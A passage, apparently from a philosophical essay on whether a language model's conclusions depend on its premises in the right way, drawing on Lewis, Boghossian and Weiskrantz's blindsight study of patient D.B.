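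Better tools of this kind could show, in more cases, that the premises affect the conclusion in the right way. That would answer Lewis's question about how a ground can affect a belief, at least in those cases. It would not show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense, or that it consciously understands anything.

Even in people, an answer can depend on the evidence in the right way without conscious experience of that evidence. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a man known as D.B., who had lost half of his field of vision after brain surgery. When they showed him lines in the blind half, he reported seeing nothing and thought he was guessing, but he could usually tell whether a line was vertical or horizontal. If they had turned the line, his answer would usually have changed with it. An experimenter who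 recorded only the lines and the answers could not have told that D.B. was unaware of seeing them.
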